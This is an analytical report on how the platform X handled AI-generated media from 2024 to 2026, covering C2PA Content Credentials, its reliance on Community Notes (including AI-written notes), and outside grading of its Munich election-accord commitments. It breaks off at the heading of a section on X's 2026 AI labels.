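# X's reliance on Community Notes over C2PA provenance and AI labels

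## What X promised in Munich, and its history with C2PA

X, called Twitter until July 2023, signed the Munich accord in February 2024, a voluntary pact among technology companies against AI-made fakes in that year's elections. For the next two years it dealt with such fakes mainly through a rule against deceptive media and through Community Notes, its system in which volunteers write and rate notes that add context to posts. It made no systematic use of provenance data, the information in a media file that records where it came from and how it was changed. X added labels for AI-made content in early March 2026, according to Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026).

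Twitter helped start the movement for provenance data, so the company knew early about the technology it later went without. How much its users lost depends on what the technology can do.

### How Content Credentials work

The main open standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in February 2021. The standard defines a signed record called Content Credentials. In a technical explainer, C2PA (2025) divides this record into three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as that the signer created or edited it. A claim connects those statements to the signer. A digital signature seals the record so that tampering can be detected.

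Two assertions are required. One lists the actions the signer performed. The other, the "hard binding", ties the record to one specific file. It usually does this with a hash, a short string that software computes from the file's data and that changes if anyone alters the data.

When someone prompts an image generator, it produces the picture, computes the hash, records the action "created", and can add the prompt as an "input ingredient". It then signs this statement of origin. ChatGPT, for example, signs with a private key belonging to OpenAI, according to software engineer Sean Goedecke. A certificate links the key to the company, much as a certificate links a secure website to its owner.

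The user then crops the picture in Photoshop. The crop changes the data, so the old hash no longer matches. Photoshop writes a second record with a new hash and signs it with an Adobe key. This record lists the earlier version as a "parent ingredient" and includes the result of checking that version's record. The generator's entry stays in the history.

Finally, the user uploads the file to a social network. If the network supports the standard, its software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and checks whether the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. The network can then choose to follow the layers back to the generator and put an AI label on the post, meaning a notice that AI made or altered the media.

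A successful check shows only that the record is intact, that it belongs to the file, and that a trusted signer issued it. C2PA says explicitly that the check does not show whether the record is true, and a correctly signed photograph can still have a false caption. The record also does not settle how much AI use warrants a label. Photographers complained that Meta was labeling ordinary photographs on Facebook and Instagram as AI-made because they had edited them in Photoshop, which attaches Content Credentials automatically. Jess Weatherbed reported in *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* (The Verge, October 2025) that Meta softened the wording to "AI Info".

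### Where the chain breaks

A screenshot is a new file without the original's provenance record. Re-saving a picture in software that ignores metadata also removes the record (PhotoWorkout, 2026). Social networks often strip it on upload, a practice that Adobe research scientist John Collomosse, cited by Weatherbed, called common. Many pictures never had a record, because the standard is opt-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* observed in May 2026 that many image tools have little incentive to adopt it. People who want to deceive will presumably use one of those tools.

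Platforms may not show an AI label even when a video was created with provenance data. OpenAI embedded Content Credentials in every clip from its video generator Sora, yet Weatherbed had seen no AI labels on Sora clips that people reposted to X, Instagram and TikTok. TikTok and Instagram's owner, Meta, both belonged to C2PA at the time, so X's absence cannot fully explain the missing labels, and membership alone would not have produced them.

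One alternative to signed metadata is a watermark, a visible or hidden signal in the image, video or sound itself. Google's hidden watermark, SynthID, survives a screenshot, according to PhotoWorkout, but carries far less information than a signed record. It shows roughly that a certain company's AI made the thing, but not how it was edited. Visible watermarks are weaker still, and Weatherbed called Sora's "laughably easy to remove". In May 2026 OpenAI began using both signed metadata and SynthID on its images, so that one could make up for the loss of the other.

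A classifier is a program that looks for traces of AI generation in a file and estimates how likely it is that AI made it. It needs no signal, so it is the only one of these methods that works on a generator whose maker refuses to cooperate, but its estimates can be wrong. OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text in July 2023 because of high error rates, and MIT Technology Review's *Cryptography may offer a solution to the massive AI-labeling problem* used the withdrawal to explain the new interest in provenance data.

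For both signed records and watermarks, the makers of generators must embed the signal, and the platforms where fakes spread, including X, must show it to people. The Verge (2026) reported that Google and the promoters of C2PA had each come to the view that both groups must act.

### Twitter's entry and exit

Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in November 2019, according to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation. The CAI promotes provenance data, while C2PA, which came later, writes the standard. Twitter helped write the CAI's 2020 technical white paper, and the CAI's director, Andy Parsons, called Twitter's staff "essential co-authors" in *Twitter joins the C2PA steering committee*.

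On 13 May 2021 Twitter joined C2PA's steering committee, which governs the coalition. C2PA (2021) said Twitter would help make the standard usable "at social media scale". Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, said the standards would help people judge the origin and authenticity of online media. C2PA published a draft of the standard that September and version 1.0 in January 2022.

Twitter left C2PA sometime between late October 2022, when Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company, and late July 2023, when MIT Technology Review wrote that it had signed on to C2PA "but dropped out after Elon Musk took over". No public record narrows the date further. In December 2024, C2PA's *Newsroom* still carried the announcement that Twitter had joined and had no notice that it had left. The coalition's rules did not require a public notice. Under the charter that C2PA adopted from its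 parent body, the Joint Development Foundation, a member leaves by writing to the chair, and the withdrawal takes effect when the letter arrives.

No public reason for the withdrawal is on record, and Weatherbed wrote that the company pulled out "without explanation". Accounts differ on which group it left. MIT Technology Review referred to C2PA, while Weatherbed named the CAI, as did IP CloseUp's *TikTok and Google Join Adobe-led Initiative* (2024), which relied on IEEE Spectrum. Twitter probably left both. X was not on C2PA's steering committee in September 2024, when Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024) listed all the members.

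In May 2023 Twitter also quit the European Union's voluntary code against disinformation (Hendrix, 2023, *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Tech Policy Press). The timing hints that Twitter may have been retreating from voluntary schemes in general rather than objecting to the C2PA standard, but this is only a guess. Users probably noticed nothing, since no major social network had adopted C2PA by July 2023. Twitter gave up a say in the effort and a plan, but it had no working feature to remove.

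### The "X" on the member list

A copy of C2PA's *Membership* page stored on 25 November 2026 lists "X" among the contributor members, the lowest of three tiers. The entry, between WritersLogic and Yakoa Inc., is just that letter, with no legal name, link or joining date.

The "X" on the membership list may be the social network or another body with the same name, and the list doesn't show which. The lack of a legal suffix doesn't help, since companies such as Canva are also listed without one. According to press coverage in late January 2026, X was still not a member. If that was right, the entry was added between then and November, a period in which the social network was introducing AI labels and had an obvious reason to join. The timing suggests that the entry refers to the social network, but doesn't prove it.

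Even on the reading most favourable to X, the entry would mean little. C2PA's introductory slides from June 2025 describe the contributor tier as free and open to all (C2PA, 2025). General membership costs $5,000, and a steering seat costs $27,000 and requires an invitation. Contributors may join only the working groups the steering committee opens to them. They have no seat on the committee and no say in decisions that need a three-quarters majority.

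By contrast, X's competitors and the largest makers of AI generators have joined C2PA. Google joined its steering committee on 8 February 2024, OpenAI in May and Meta in September. In May 2024, TikTok became the first major social network to support the standard, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers*. TikTok moved up to the steering committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had by then labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That figure combines Content Credentials, hidden watermarks and creators' own disclosures, so it does not show how many of the labels came from Content Credentials.

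A company's C2PA membership tier is weak evidence of whether it uses the standard. The charter doesn't require any member, even a steering member, to market anything based on it. The specification and the basic code are open to anyone, so X could have read Content Credentials on upload at any time since 2022 without belonging to C2PA.

### What the accord asked for

Twenty companies signed the Munich accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, and the number later rose to 27. X's signature was a surprise because an earlier announcement of the pact had not mentioned the company, according to *Big Tech companies sign accord to combat AI-generated election disinformation*, an Associated Press report in Euronews. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, promised to work with other companies against AI threats "while also protecting free speech and maximizing transparency".

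AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates, election officials or other key figures in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It doesn't cover AI-written text or older kinds of manipulation that don't use AI, though the signatories acknowledged that the older methods can do the same damage. The signatories set themselves seven broad goals and eight commitments.

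| Commitment | Wording that leaves room |
|---|---|
| Develop and implement technology against deceptive AI election content | The work "could include" provenance methods; machine-readable marks "as appropriate" |
| Assess AI models for the risks they present | Only models "in scope", which leaves out research demos and most business products |
| Detect such content on their platforms | "Seeking to detect"; methods "might include" four options |
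| Address what they detect | "Seeking to appropriately address", consistent with free expression |
| Build resilience across the industry | Share best practices; "exploring pathways" to share tools |
| Be transparent about how they address it | "For instance" by publishing policies |
| Engage with civil society and academics | "Continuing to engage" |
| Foster public awareness | "Supporting efforts", for instance education campaigns |

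The AI Elections Accord's press release, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), further qualifies the commitments by saying they apply "where they are relevant" to the services a company provides.

The accord did not require signatories to join C2PA or use its standard. It names C2PA once, alongside SynthID, as an example of what the technical work could involve. Its provenance goal, to attach signals of origin "where appropriate and technically feasible", applies mostly to companies whose tools generate media. Its detection goal is more relevant to a platform like X because it mentions "reading provenance signals across platforms", though again as one possible method.

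The commitments to detect and to address matter most for X as a platform. To meet the commitment to detect, a company might use detection technology, read identifiers that follow open standards, let creators disclose their use of AI, "and/or" give the public a way to report suspected fakes. Because of the "and/or", a report button alone would be enough on a literal reading. To meet the commitment to address, a company might publish policies and work to provide context that makes clear AI was involved. X could fairly argue that its media rule and Community Notes did this. Its position was weaker on detection, since a volunteer can only write a note about a fake that somebody has already spotted.

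The signatories set up no auditor, no reporting schedule and no penalty. The Associated Press called the accord "largely symbolic" and noted that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the looseness, saying that each company had its own content policies and that nobody was trying to impose "a straitjacket on everybody". That plausibly explains how TikTok, Microsoft and Musk's X could all sign the same accord, but the looseness also left outsiders with little to check. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, complained later in 2024 that nobody could judge how well the companies had kept their promises, "given their lack of reporting", and asked each for monthly reports on new policies and spending on detection.

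The commitments ran "through 2024", and the accord's text has no renewal clause, although the Munich Security Conference's page *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists a round table on the accord in February 2025. X introduced its AI labels fourteen months after the pledges expired.

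## How X's media rule and Community Notes deal with AI-made media

### The rule against deceptive media

Through the 2024 elections, X used its *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (April 2023). To break this rule, a post had to be likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. The media also had to be either significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated, or shared deceptively or with false context.

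The rule therefore applied to more than AI-made media, since posting an old war photograph with a false date could violate it. It also did not restrict most AI-made media. Someone who posted an AI-made landscape as art, for example, deceived nobody and did not have to label it.

X required users to delete posts that posed a serious risk of harm. If the risk was less serious, X could add a label or warning to the post, turn off its likes and reposts, or reduce its reach. It could also lock or suspend accounts that kept sharing such material.

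By April 2025 X had folded this rule into a broader one, X's *Authenticity* (2025), which was still in place in June 2026. Its core is much the same. Users may not share fabricated or altered media as authentic if the change fundamentally alters its meaning and could cause the harms described above. They also may not present genuine media in a deceptive context. The rule's examples include media that simulates a real person, "especially through use of algorithms or broader artificial intelligence". Users may share manipulated media in non-deceptive ways, so harmless AI media still needs no label under this rule.

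The written sanctions did change. X now lists deletion, reduced reach, loss of features, and locked or suspended accounts, but no longer lists a label on the offending post. The single line about non-deceptive sharing is all that remains of the exemptions for satire, cartoons and commentary. In its *California Terms of Service Report*, a filing with the state, X said it made the merger "without removing or changing any current policy language", which is hard to reconcile with the differences between the two pages.

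Under both versions of the rule, X may take no action when it cannot reliably tell whether media is misleading. This will often be the case with convincing AI fakes, which leaves much of the work of flagging them to Community Notes.

### From a fake image to a note

Suppose someone posts an AI-made photograph of ballots burning behind a polling station. A contributor, a volunteer who has earned the right to write notes, drafts a short one with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The software records these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, according to *Community Notes by X*.

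The bridging algorithm then looks for numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the published model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall mean, and the rater intercept, i_u, measures how generous a rater is in general. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, are positions on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The note's score is its intercept, i_n, which measures the appeal that remains after the model accounts for generosity and viewpoint.

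A note that scores 0.40 or above gets the status "Helpful", and X can show it. A note that scores −0.08 or below gets the status "Not Helpful", and one with a score in between stays at "Needs More Ratings". These were the thresholds in the November 2026 paper, which was based on running X's open-source code with only its core scorer.

The software receives no data on which party a rater supports. It infers the scale from which raters agree with each other. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) warn in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* against reading the two ends of the scale as named political camps.

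The fitting procedure also penalises large values, and the penalty weight is five times as high for intercepts (0.15) as for factors (0.03). When viewpoint and quality could explain the same ratings equally well, the model therefore attributes them mostly to viewpoint. This is why, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains, a high note intercept indicates support across different kinds of raters.

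A small example makes this concrete. Take μ as 0.17, the value that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) gives for X's full dataset. Let 20 people of average generosity (i_u = 0) rate the note about the burning ballots. One camp has a rater factor of +1 and the other −1. With those numbers held fixed, fitting the note's intercept and factor gives these results:

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Note's score | Outcome |
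|---|---|---|---|
| 15 from camp A, all helpful; 5 from camp B, all not helpful | 75% | 0.33 | Not shown |
| 20 from camp A, all helpful; none from camp B | 100% | 0.14 | Not shown |
| 10 from each camp, 8 helpful and 2 not helpful in each | 80% | 0.63 | Shown |

In the 15-to-5 case the note's factor comes out at about 0.5. The predicted rating for camp A is then 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1, and for camp B it is 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0, which matches what they did. Another hundred supporters from camp A would barely move the score. When camp A alone votes, the ratings fix only the sum of the note's intercept and factor, about 0.83, and the uneven penalty assigns five-sixths of that to viewpoint. (The real system fits every rater and note together and runs further checks, so actual scores would differ.)

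Under this design, an accurate note also fails if one camp won't accept it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes such a case from that year's Los Angeles mayoral election. Influencers and Elon Musk spread a claim that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. Both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none cleared the rating process.

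If our note reaches the threshold, X still doesn't show it immediately. As of March 2025, X held every note for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to 180 minutes if a second model predicted that the note would lose its Helpful status. The note then appears under the post. X doesn't label or remove the post unless it also breaks the rules.

The last step matters most for images. A contributor can mark a note as being about the picture rather than the post, which makes it a media note. X then shows the note on every post where its software finds the same picture. Social Media Today reported that this began as a pilot on 30 May 2023 and was later extended to video. In 2024 X let only contributors with a strong writing record create media notes. It also linked each rating of a media note to the post where the rater had seen it, to spot posts the note didn't fit.

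### X's argument for notes

Four months after signing the Munich accord, X defended this approach in a letter to Senator Mark Warner. Fernández (2024), who ran X's government affairs in the United States and Canada, wrote that Community Notes reduced the company's reliance on moderation that was "more centralized, manual and bespoke". He added that the public chose which notes appeared and that "X does not write, rate, or moderate notes" unless a note broke the rules.

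He also cited a University of Giessen study in which people across the political spectrum trusted notes significantly more than simple misinformation flags, and in which notes did more to help them identify misleading posts. This is a reasonable argument against flags that call a post false without giving a reason, but it has little bearing on AI labels. Those labels make a narrower claim, and the study, as Fernández described it, did not test them.

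According to Fernández, contributors had written about 3,500 media notes, and X was showing them on more than 331,000 posts, or roughly 95 posts per note. People had seen these notes over 1.1 billion times. The number of posts per note probably varies widely, because he mentioned that some notes matched thousands of posts. Media notes cover photoshopped pictures, miscaptioned war footage and video game clips as well as deepfake audio, so these figures don't count only AI fakes.

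That breadth is an advantage over provenance data, since a volunteer who recognises footage from a different war can correct the false caption. But volunteers write notes to explain why a post misleads, while a provenance label gives only the origin of the media. A complete provenance system would label a harmless AI portrait, but Community Notes volunteers would have no particular reason to write about it.

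In practice, some volunteers have used notes as makeshift AI labels. Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) used notes to find AI-made media on X, and most of what they found was neither political nor malicious.

Community Notes on AI-generated images often don't mention that AI was involved. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) started with 1.8 million notes that contributors wrote on misleading posts between January 2021 and January 2026, then narrowed these to about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts that involved images or videos. The researchers used keywords and an AI model to sort the media into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated. In a hand check of 600 pairs, the sorting agreed with human judgment 91% of the time for AI images and 87% for AI videos. About 40% of the notes on AI-generated images didn't explicitly refer to AI. A contributor might instead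 disprove the picture with satellite imagery of the real place, which corrects the false claim but doesn't tell readers whether AI made the picture.

### What notes do to a post's spread

Fernández cited outside research in which users reposted a post 61% less often after it got a note. In another study Fernández cited, reposts fell by around 50% and deletions by the author rose by 80%. Chrysidis and colleagues summarise X's own tests during the pilot, in which people who saw a note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost the misleading tweet.

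The same review also cites Chuai and colleagues (2024), who found no significant reduction in engagement with misleading posts after the feature's full launch, probably because the notes came too late.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a post would get 90% of its reposts before its note appears, and the note halves the rest. A researcher who counts only the later reposts sees a 50% drop, but the post's total falls by 5%. Notes seem to work on the people who see them, but it is unclear how many people see the post before the note appears.

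These studies all deal with misleading posts in general, so they don't settle whether a note on an AI-made picture has the same effect. Speed may matter more for AI-made media, though. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated images' share of the most viral 1% of noted posts was 1.56 times their share of all noted posts. The ratio was 1.25 for AI-generated videos and slightly below 1 for miscaptioned media.

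### How long a fake goes without a note

Contributors are slower to write notes on AI-made media. In the same dataset, the median post with an AI-generated image was 11.7 hours old when a contributor wrote its first note, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images and 8.5 for edited ones. For AI-generated videos, the median was 11.3 hours.

That is only the time until somebody writes a note. Raters must then reach a verdict, which took a median of about six hours in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the think tank R Street Institute's June 2026 study of notes on all subjects. If the six hours start when the writer submits the note, as seems likely, an AI-made image might typically circulate for 17 or 18 hours before a note appears. This estimate is rough because it adds medians from two different samples, and R Street's covers only notes that got a verdict.

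X reported a shorter delay. Fernández put the median time from post to visible note at five hours in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023. He excluded media notes because they appear instantly on new posts with a picture that already has one. He wrote that more than 80% of noted posts were showing media notes. The long wait therefore mainly affects the first posts of a fake, and later copies can carry the note from the start. This is a strong point in X's favour, although the figures are the company's own.

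Some of the delay comes from the scoring method. After accounting for viewpoint, the model gives careless raters as much influence over a note's score as careful ones. Goyal and colleagues tried giving more weight to raters whose judgments more consistently reflect a note's quality. In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, this method matched the existing model's accuracy with 26 to 40% fewer ratings on notes with many ratings.

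### Notes that never appear

Only about 11.5% of Community Notes are published, according to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2025), whose work Chrysidis and colleagues also summarise. The share was lower in the three days before the 2024 US election, when fewer than 6% of roughly 15,000 notes reached Helpful status, according to Poynter (2024). Only about 13% of the notes concerned the election.

The problem persisted into the 2026 midterms. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of a sample of false midterm claims (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). This figure again covers misleading posts of every kind, not only those with AI-made media.

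AI-made media does somewhat better once a contributor has noticed it. In the data of Chrysidis and colleagues, raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36.2% of the posts with AI-generated videos, compared with about 30% for miscaptioned or edited videos. For AI-generated images the figure was 30.5%, about the same as for edited images. Verdicts on AI videos were also more favourable, with 81.4% of them "Helpful", a share so high that it must exclude notes still awaiting ratings. Even so, most noted posts with AI-made media got no verdict on any note. The data also omits fakes that no contributor noticed, so the true coverage of AI-made media is lower than these figures.

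Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agree more readily on AI media because it still contains visible flaws. If so, that agreement may not last. They tested six automated detectors on about 21,700 images from noted posts, half of them AI-generated. The most accurate classified 69.9% of the images correctly, and every detector caught a smaller share of the AI images from late 2025 than of those from early 2023.

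One of the six was Grok 4.1 Fast, made by Musk's AI company. The model's detection rate fell from 61% to 46% over that period. Contributors often link to Grok's answers as evidence that an image is fake.

### AI systems as note writers

X has responded to the shortage of notes mainly by letting AI write them. Since late 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI writers to Community Notes, while human contributors still do the rating. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note on a flagged post and revises it as contributors rate it and suggest changes, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

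In early results, AI-written notes succeeded more often than human ones. R Street Institute examined public data from September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that got a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of the human notes. AI notes reached a verdict only slightly sooner, after a median of 6.0 hours compared with 6.3 for human notes. AI writers may have done better partly because they chose easier posts. Raters' most common complaint was that the AI notes were unnecessary.

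By the autumn of 2026, X itself had become the largest author of Community Notes. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-source AI writer that X's engineers built. X ran six accounts with this writer, and in September they produced 55% of all notes that reached Helpful status, according to *Briefing*, a newsletter item by DiResta and the editors of the outlet Indicator (2026).

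Fernández's assurance that X does not write notes was therefore out of date. X now drafts most of the notes users see, although contributors still decide which ones appear. This weakens X's claim to decentralised moderation, which was the first part of its argument in 2024.

The extra output also hasn't cleared the backlog. In June the six accounts generated about 240,000 drafts, and about 3,600 of them became Helpful notes. In October, 88% of all notes were still waiting for enough ratings, a share DiResta and her co-authors called "pretty stable" over three years. An AI writer can draft a note on a fake image within minutes, but enough people from both camps still need to rate it.

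## How outside evaluators scored X on the Munich pledges

The Munich accord had no auditor, so any check on X had to come from outside. The most detailed check is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, published on 13 February 2025, a year after the signing. It grades all 27 signatories on the accord's eight commitments. X met one, partially met four and did not meet three. The grades describe X in 2024, before it had AI labels.

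### How the grading worked

Companies had three chances to report their progress. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask the signatories what they had done, and about 85% gave him some information. In September the accord's website published updates from the companies, though fewer than half sent one. In December the Brennan Center sent its own request to all 27 companies, and twelve answered.

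The researchers read each statement and gave it one of three grades per commitment: "commitment met per self-report", partial satisfaction per self-report, or "failure to report/no progress". They marked a commitment "N/A" if it did not fit the company's business. For example, they didn't expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive posts.

A company gets the lowest grade if it did nothing or if it acted but didn't mention it. The Brennan Center's detailed grading table shortens this grade to "Commitment not met", which sounds more like a finding about conduct than it is.

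The Brennan Center says each company's composite score takes its highest grade on each commitment from the three reports, and the table follows this rule. Amazon, for example, sent nothing to the accord's website, and its letter to Warner earned "partially met" for assessing its models. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon to the December request, described red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. That reply earned "met" even though it arrived twelve days after the deadline, so Amazon's composite is "met". OpenAI failed to meet the same commitment in two reports but met it in the third, so its composite is also "met". The composites for Anthropic, GitHub and Meta fit the rule too.

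A company therefore needed only one good answer and never lost credit by staying silent later. X responded at only one of its three chances. It has no entry in *Progress by company*, the AI Elections Accord's September 2024 updates, and it did not answer the December request. Its composite is the grade for a single letter, which Fernández sent to Warner on 7 June 2024.

### X's grades beside TikTok's

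| Commitment | X | Reason given for X's grade | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology against deceptive AI election content, including provenance methods | Not met | Not addressed | Met |
| Assess AI models for risk | Not met | Not addressed | Partially met |
| Detect such content | Partially met | No mention of detection technology or of reading provenance data | Met |
| Address such content | Met | None | Met |
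| Work across the industry | Not met | Not addressed | Met |
| Be transparent to the public | Partially met | Nothing specific to AI election fakes, removals or provenance research | Met |
| Engage with civil society and experts | Partially met | No collaboration with civil society or academia | Partially met |
| Foster public awareness | Partially met | No education campaigns or other initiatives | Met |

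TikTok reported on all three occasions, but in the Brennan Center's table its letter to Warner alone earned the same grades as its composite, so its lead does not come from reporting more often. X gave a less substantial answer to the same request. Snap, which owns Snapchat, also replied only to Warner, and it met four commitments and partially met the other four.

The biggest practical difference was in labelling. According to TikTok's entry on the AI Elections Accord website, by September 2024 it was reading Content Credentials on uploads, and more than 37 million creators had used its tool for labelling their own AI-made content. X had neither feature. However, TikTok's grades are also based on its own reporting, and Weatherbed later saw Sora clips on TikTok without AI labels.

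Ranking the companies by failed commitments can also be misleading, because it puts X ahead of LinkedIn, which was already labelling AI-made media that carried Content Credentials when X was not. The Brennan Center gave LinkedIn five grades of "not met", two more than X. LinkedIn had reported on its labels but said little about anything else.

X's failure on model assessment also needs a qualification. "N/A" might have been fair if X had only run a social network, but X was already offering the chatbot Grok to paying users, and Fernández's letter did not mention it.

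### The commitment X met

X earned its only "met" for addressing deceptive AI content. The Brennan Center's entry cites Community Notes and X's rules against spam, deceptive media, impersonation and election interference.

X's Civic Integrity policy on election interference prohibited posts that misled people about when, where or how to vote. Fernández wrote that X would label such posts and stop users from liking, sharing or bookmarking them. X's synthetic media policy covered fakes of candidates and officials.

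X had the necessary rules on paper. But the Brennan Center accepted companies' claims without checking them, and the letter contains little about enforcement that anyone could have checked. Fernández did not say how many AI-made election fakes X had labelled or removed. He wrote that X "would put visible labels" on deepfakes that a credible source had debunked, which describes a policy rather than its enforcement. Nearly all the performance figures in his letter concern Community Notes.

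GitHub, a site where programmers share code, told Warner that it had banned projects designed to produce disinformation. The Brennan Center graded this "partially met" because the ban did not specifically cover AI election content. In its September update, GitHub added that it had acted against offending projects, and the grade rose to "met". The table gives no reason for the rise. If the grade rose because GitHub reported enforcement, the evaluators judged X more leniently, since X got the top grade without reporting any action against AI-made election fakes.

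The pledge was loose enough for written policies and Community Notes to satisfy it, so "met" is a fair grade, but it doesn't show whether X caught many fakes.

The evaluators also seem to have misunderstood Community Notes. Their table describes the system as presenting the "highest-voted options", although Fernández had explained that notes "do not work by majority rules". The mistake probably didn't change the grade, but it suggests they read the letter quickly.

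### Should X's plans have counted?

More seriously, the Brennan Center's table omits two plans that Fernández described to Warner. He said X was working on features that would let users label their own content as AI-generated, and that it was "exploring product interventions" to help it detect such content. The table marks the commitment on technology "Not addressed".

That misdescribes the letter. The commitment covers ways of identifying AI-made content, including classifiers, so X's work on detection belonged there, even though Fernández described it vaguely. The planned user labels fit better under the commitment to detect, which mentions disclosure by creators. X was already rated "partially met" on that commitment, and an unfinished feature would hardly have raised the rating to "met".

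It is harder to decide whether a plan deserves any credit. The accord ran only through 2024, Fernández gave no launch date, and voters can't benefit from a label that doesn't exist yet. If evaluators give credit for plans, companies can earn good grades just by announcing them. But the signatories promised to develop technology as well as deploy it, and development takes time, so a company that is building a labelling tool has done more towards that promise than one that isn't.

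The Brennan Center usually gave partial credit for unfinished technology:

| Company | Unfinished work | Grade in that report |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | Deepfake detector due for release soon | Partially met |
| McAfee | Audio deepfake detector in development | Partially met |
| OpenAI | Image classifier in development | Partially met |
| Inflection | Research into methods such as embedding data in AI output | Partially met |
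| LG AI Research | Report on AI ethics due in February 2025 | Not met |

Inflection is the closest match to X because it was graded on the same technology commitment and also described research without a finished product. LG's report was a publication, not a tool, so its lower grade is weaker evidence of how the evaluators treated technology. By the standard they applied to Inflection, X should also have received "partially met". It would then have met one commitment, partially met five and failed two, still far behind TikTok.

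The table has a similar flaw in how it treats industry cooperation, but the grade there is justified. Contrary to the table, Fernández did address the subject, closing his letter with a promise to "explore ways to collaborate with fellow signatories" on best practices. But he named nothing that X had already done with them. Trend Micro had told Warner that it was potentially open to sharing information, and the Brennan Center graded that response "not met" as well, because it described no existing effort.

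X also could easily have corrected the record when the Brennan Center asked companies in December for "specific actions your company has taken" and any new developments. Schrantz answered that request for Amazon, but X sent nothing. It could have reported whether its labels were ready, or at least pointed to the plans in its letter.

The labels arrived in March 2026, 21 months after the letter. Automatic detection took longer. X was testing a way to detect and tag AI-generated posts in November 2026, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). The plans seem to have been real, but the results came far too late for the elections that the accord was meant to protect. The consistent grade for the letter would have been "partially met", though "not met" better describes what voters got in 2024.

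### Other outside judgements

Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, assessed the accord as a whole and did not grade X. In 2024, its *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections* criticised the pledges as too vague to hold companies to. The signatories had promised "reasonable precautions" without defining "reasonable", and nobody had agreed on what counted as a "swift" or "proportionate" response. Companies also didn't specify whether software or staff would enforce their AI rules, while social networks had been laying off the staff who did such work.

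The tracker lists X as a signatory and describes separate election or AI policies from Snapchat, TikTok, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft, but none from X. This is weak evidence about X because the tracker may not have covered every company's announcements, and X did have relevant rules.

A second article, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve*, urged companies in February 2025 to continue the work as the accord's term was ending, and faulted the accord for lacking concrete benchmarks. It also called the transparency commitments weak compared with the Santa Clara Principles, which ask social media companies for figures on enforcement and on the accuracy of automated decisions. The evaluators could have used such figures to test X's "met" score for addressing fakes.

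The article directly criticized X only once, for making access to its data "prohibitively expensive" for researchers. This affects the grades because an outsider would need to collect a large sample of fakes and see what happened to each to find out how often X enforced its synthetic media policy. Community Notes, which X preferred to talk about and which the policy was supposed to back up, was much easier to study because X published the notes and ratings daily at no charge.

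On 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Library, which provides research for UK MPs, published *AI content labelling*, a briefing by Rough and Clift. It reportedly found no specific AI-labelling measure at X beyond Community Notes. That would fit the other evidence about X at the time, but the finding is second-hand. The law firm RPC's summary, *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026), names LinkedIn and Meta among the companies adopting provenance standards but does not mention X.

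According to RPC, the briefing separates "impact-based" labels, which flag content that could mislead or harm people, from "process-based" labels, which explain how the content was made. Community Notes comes close to the impact-based kind, but X had no equivalent of the process-based kind at the time.

Some of the research in the briefing supports X's preference for context. General "AI-generated" labels tend to make people trust and share content less even when it is true, and they don't always help people tell true from false. A note that explains what is wrong with a picture may avoid that problem if it is shown. These findings are a reason to design AI labels carefully, but they don't show that X was right to have none.

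## The AI labels X added in 2026 and how often they appear

### From a warning to a "Made with AI" switch

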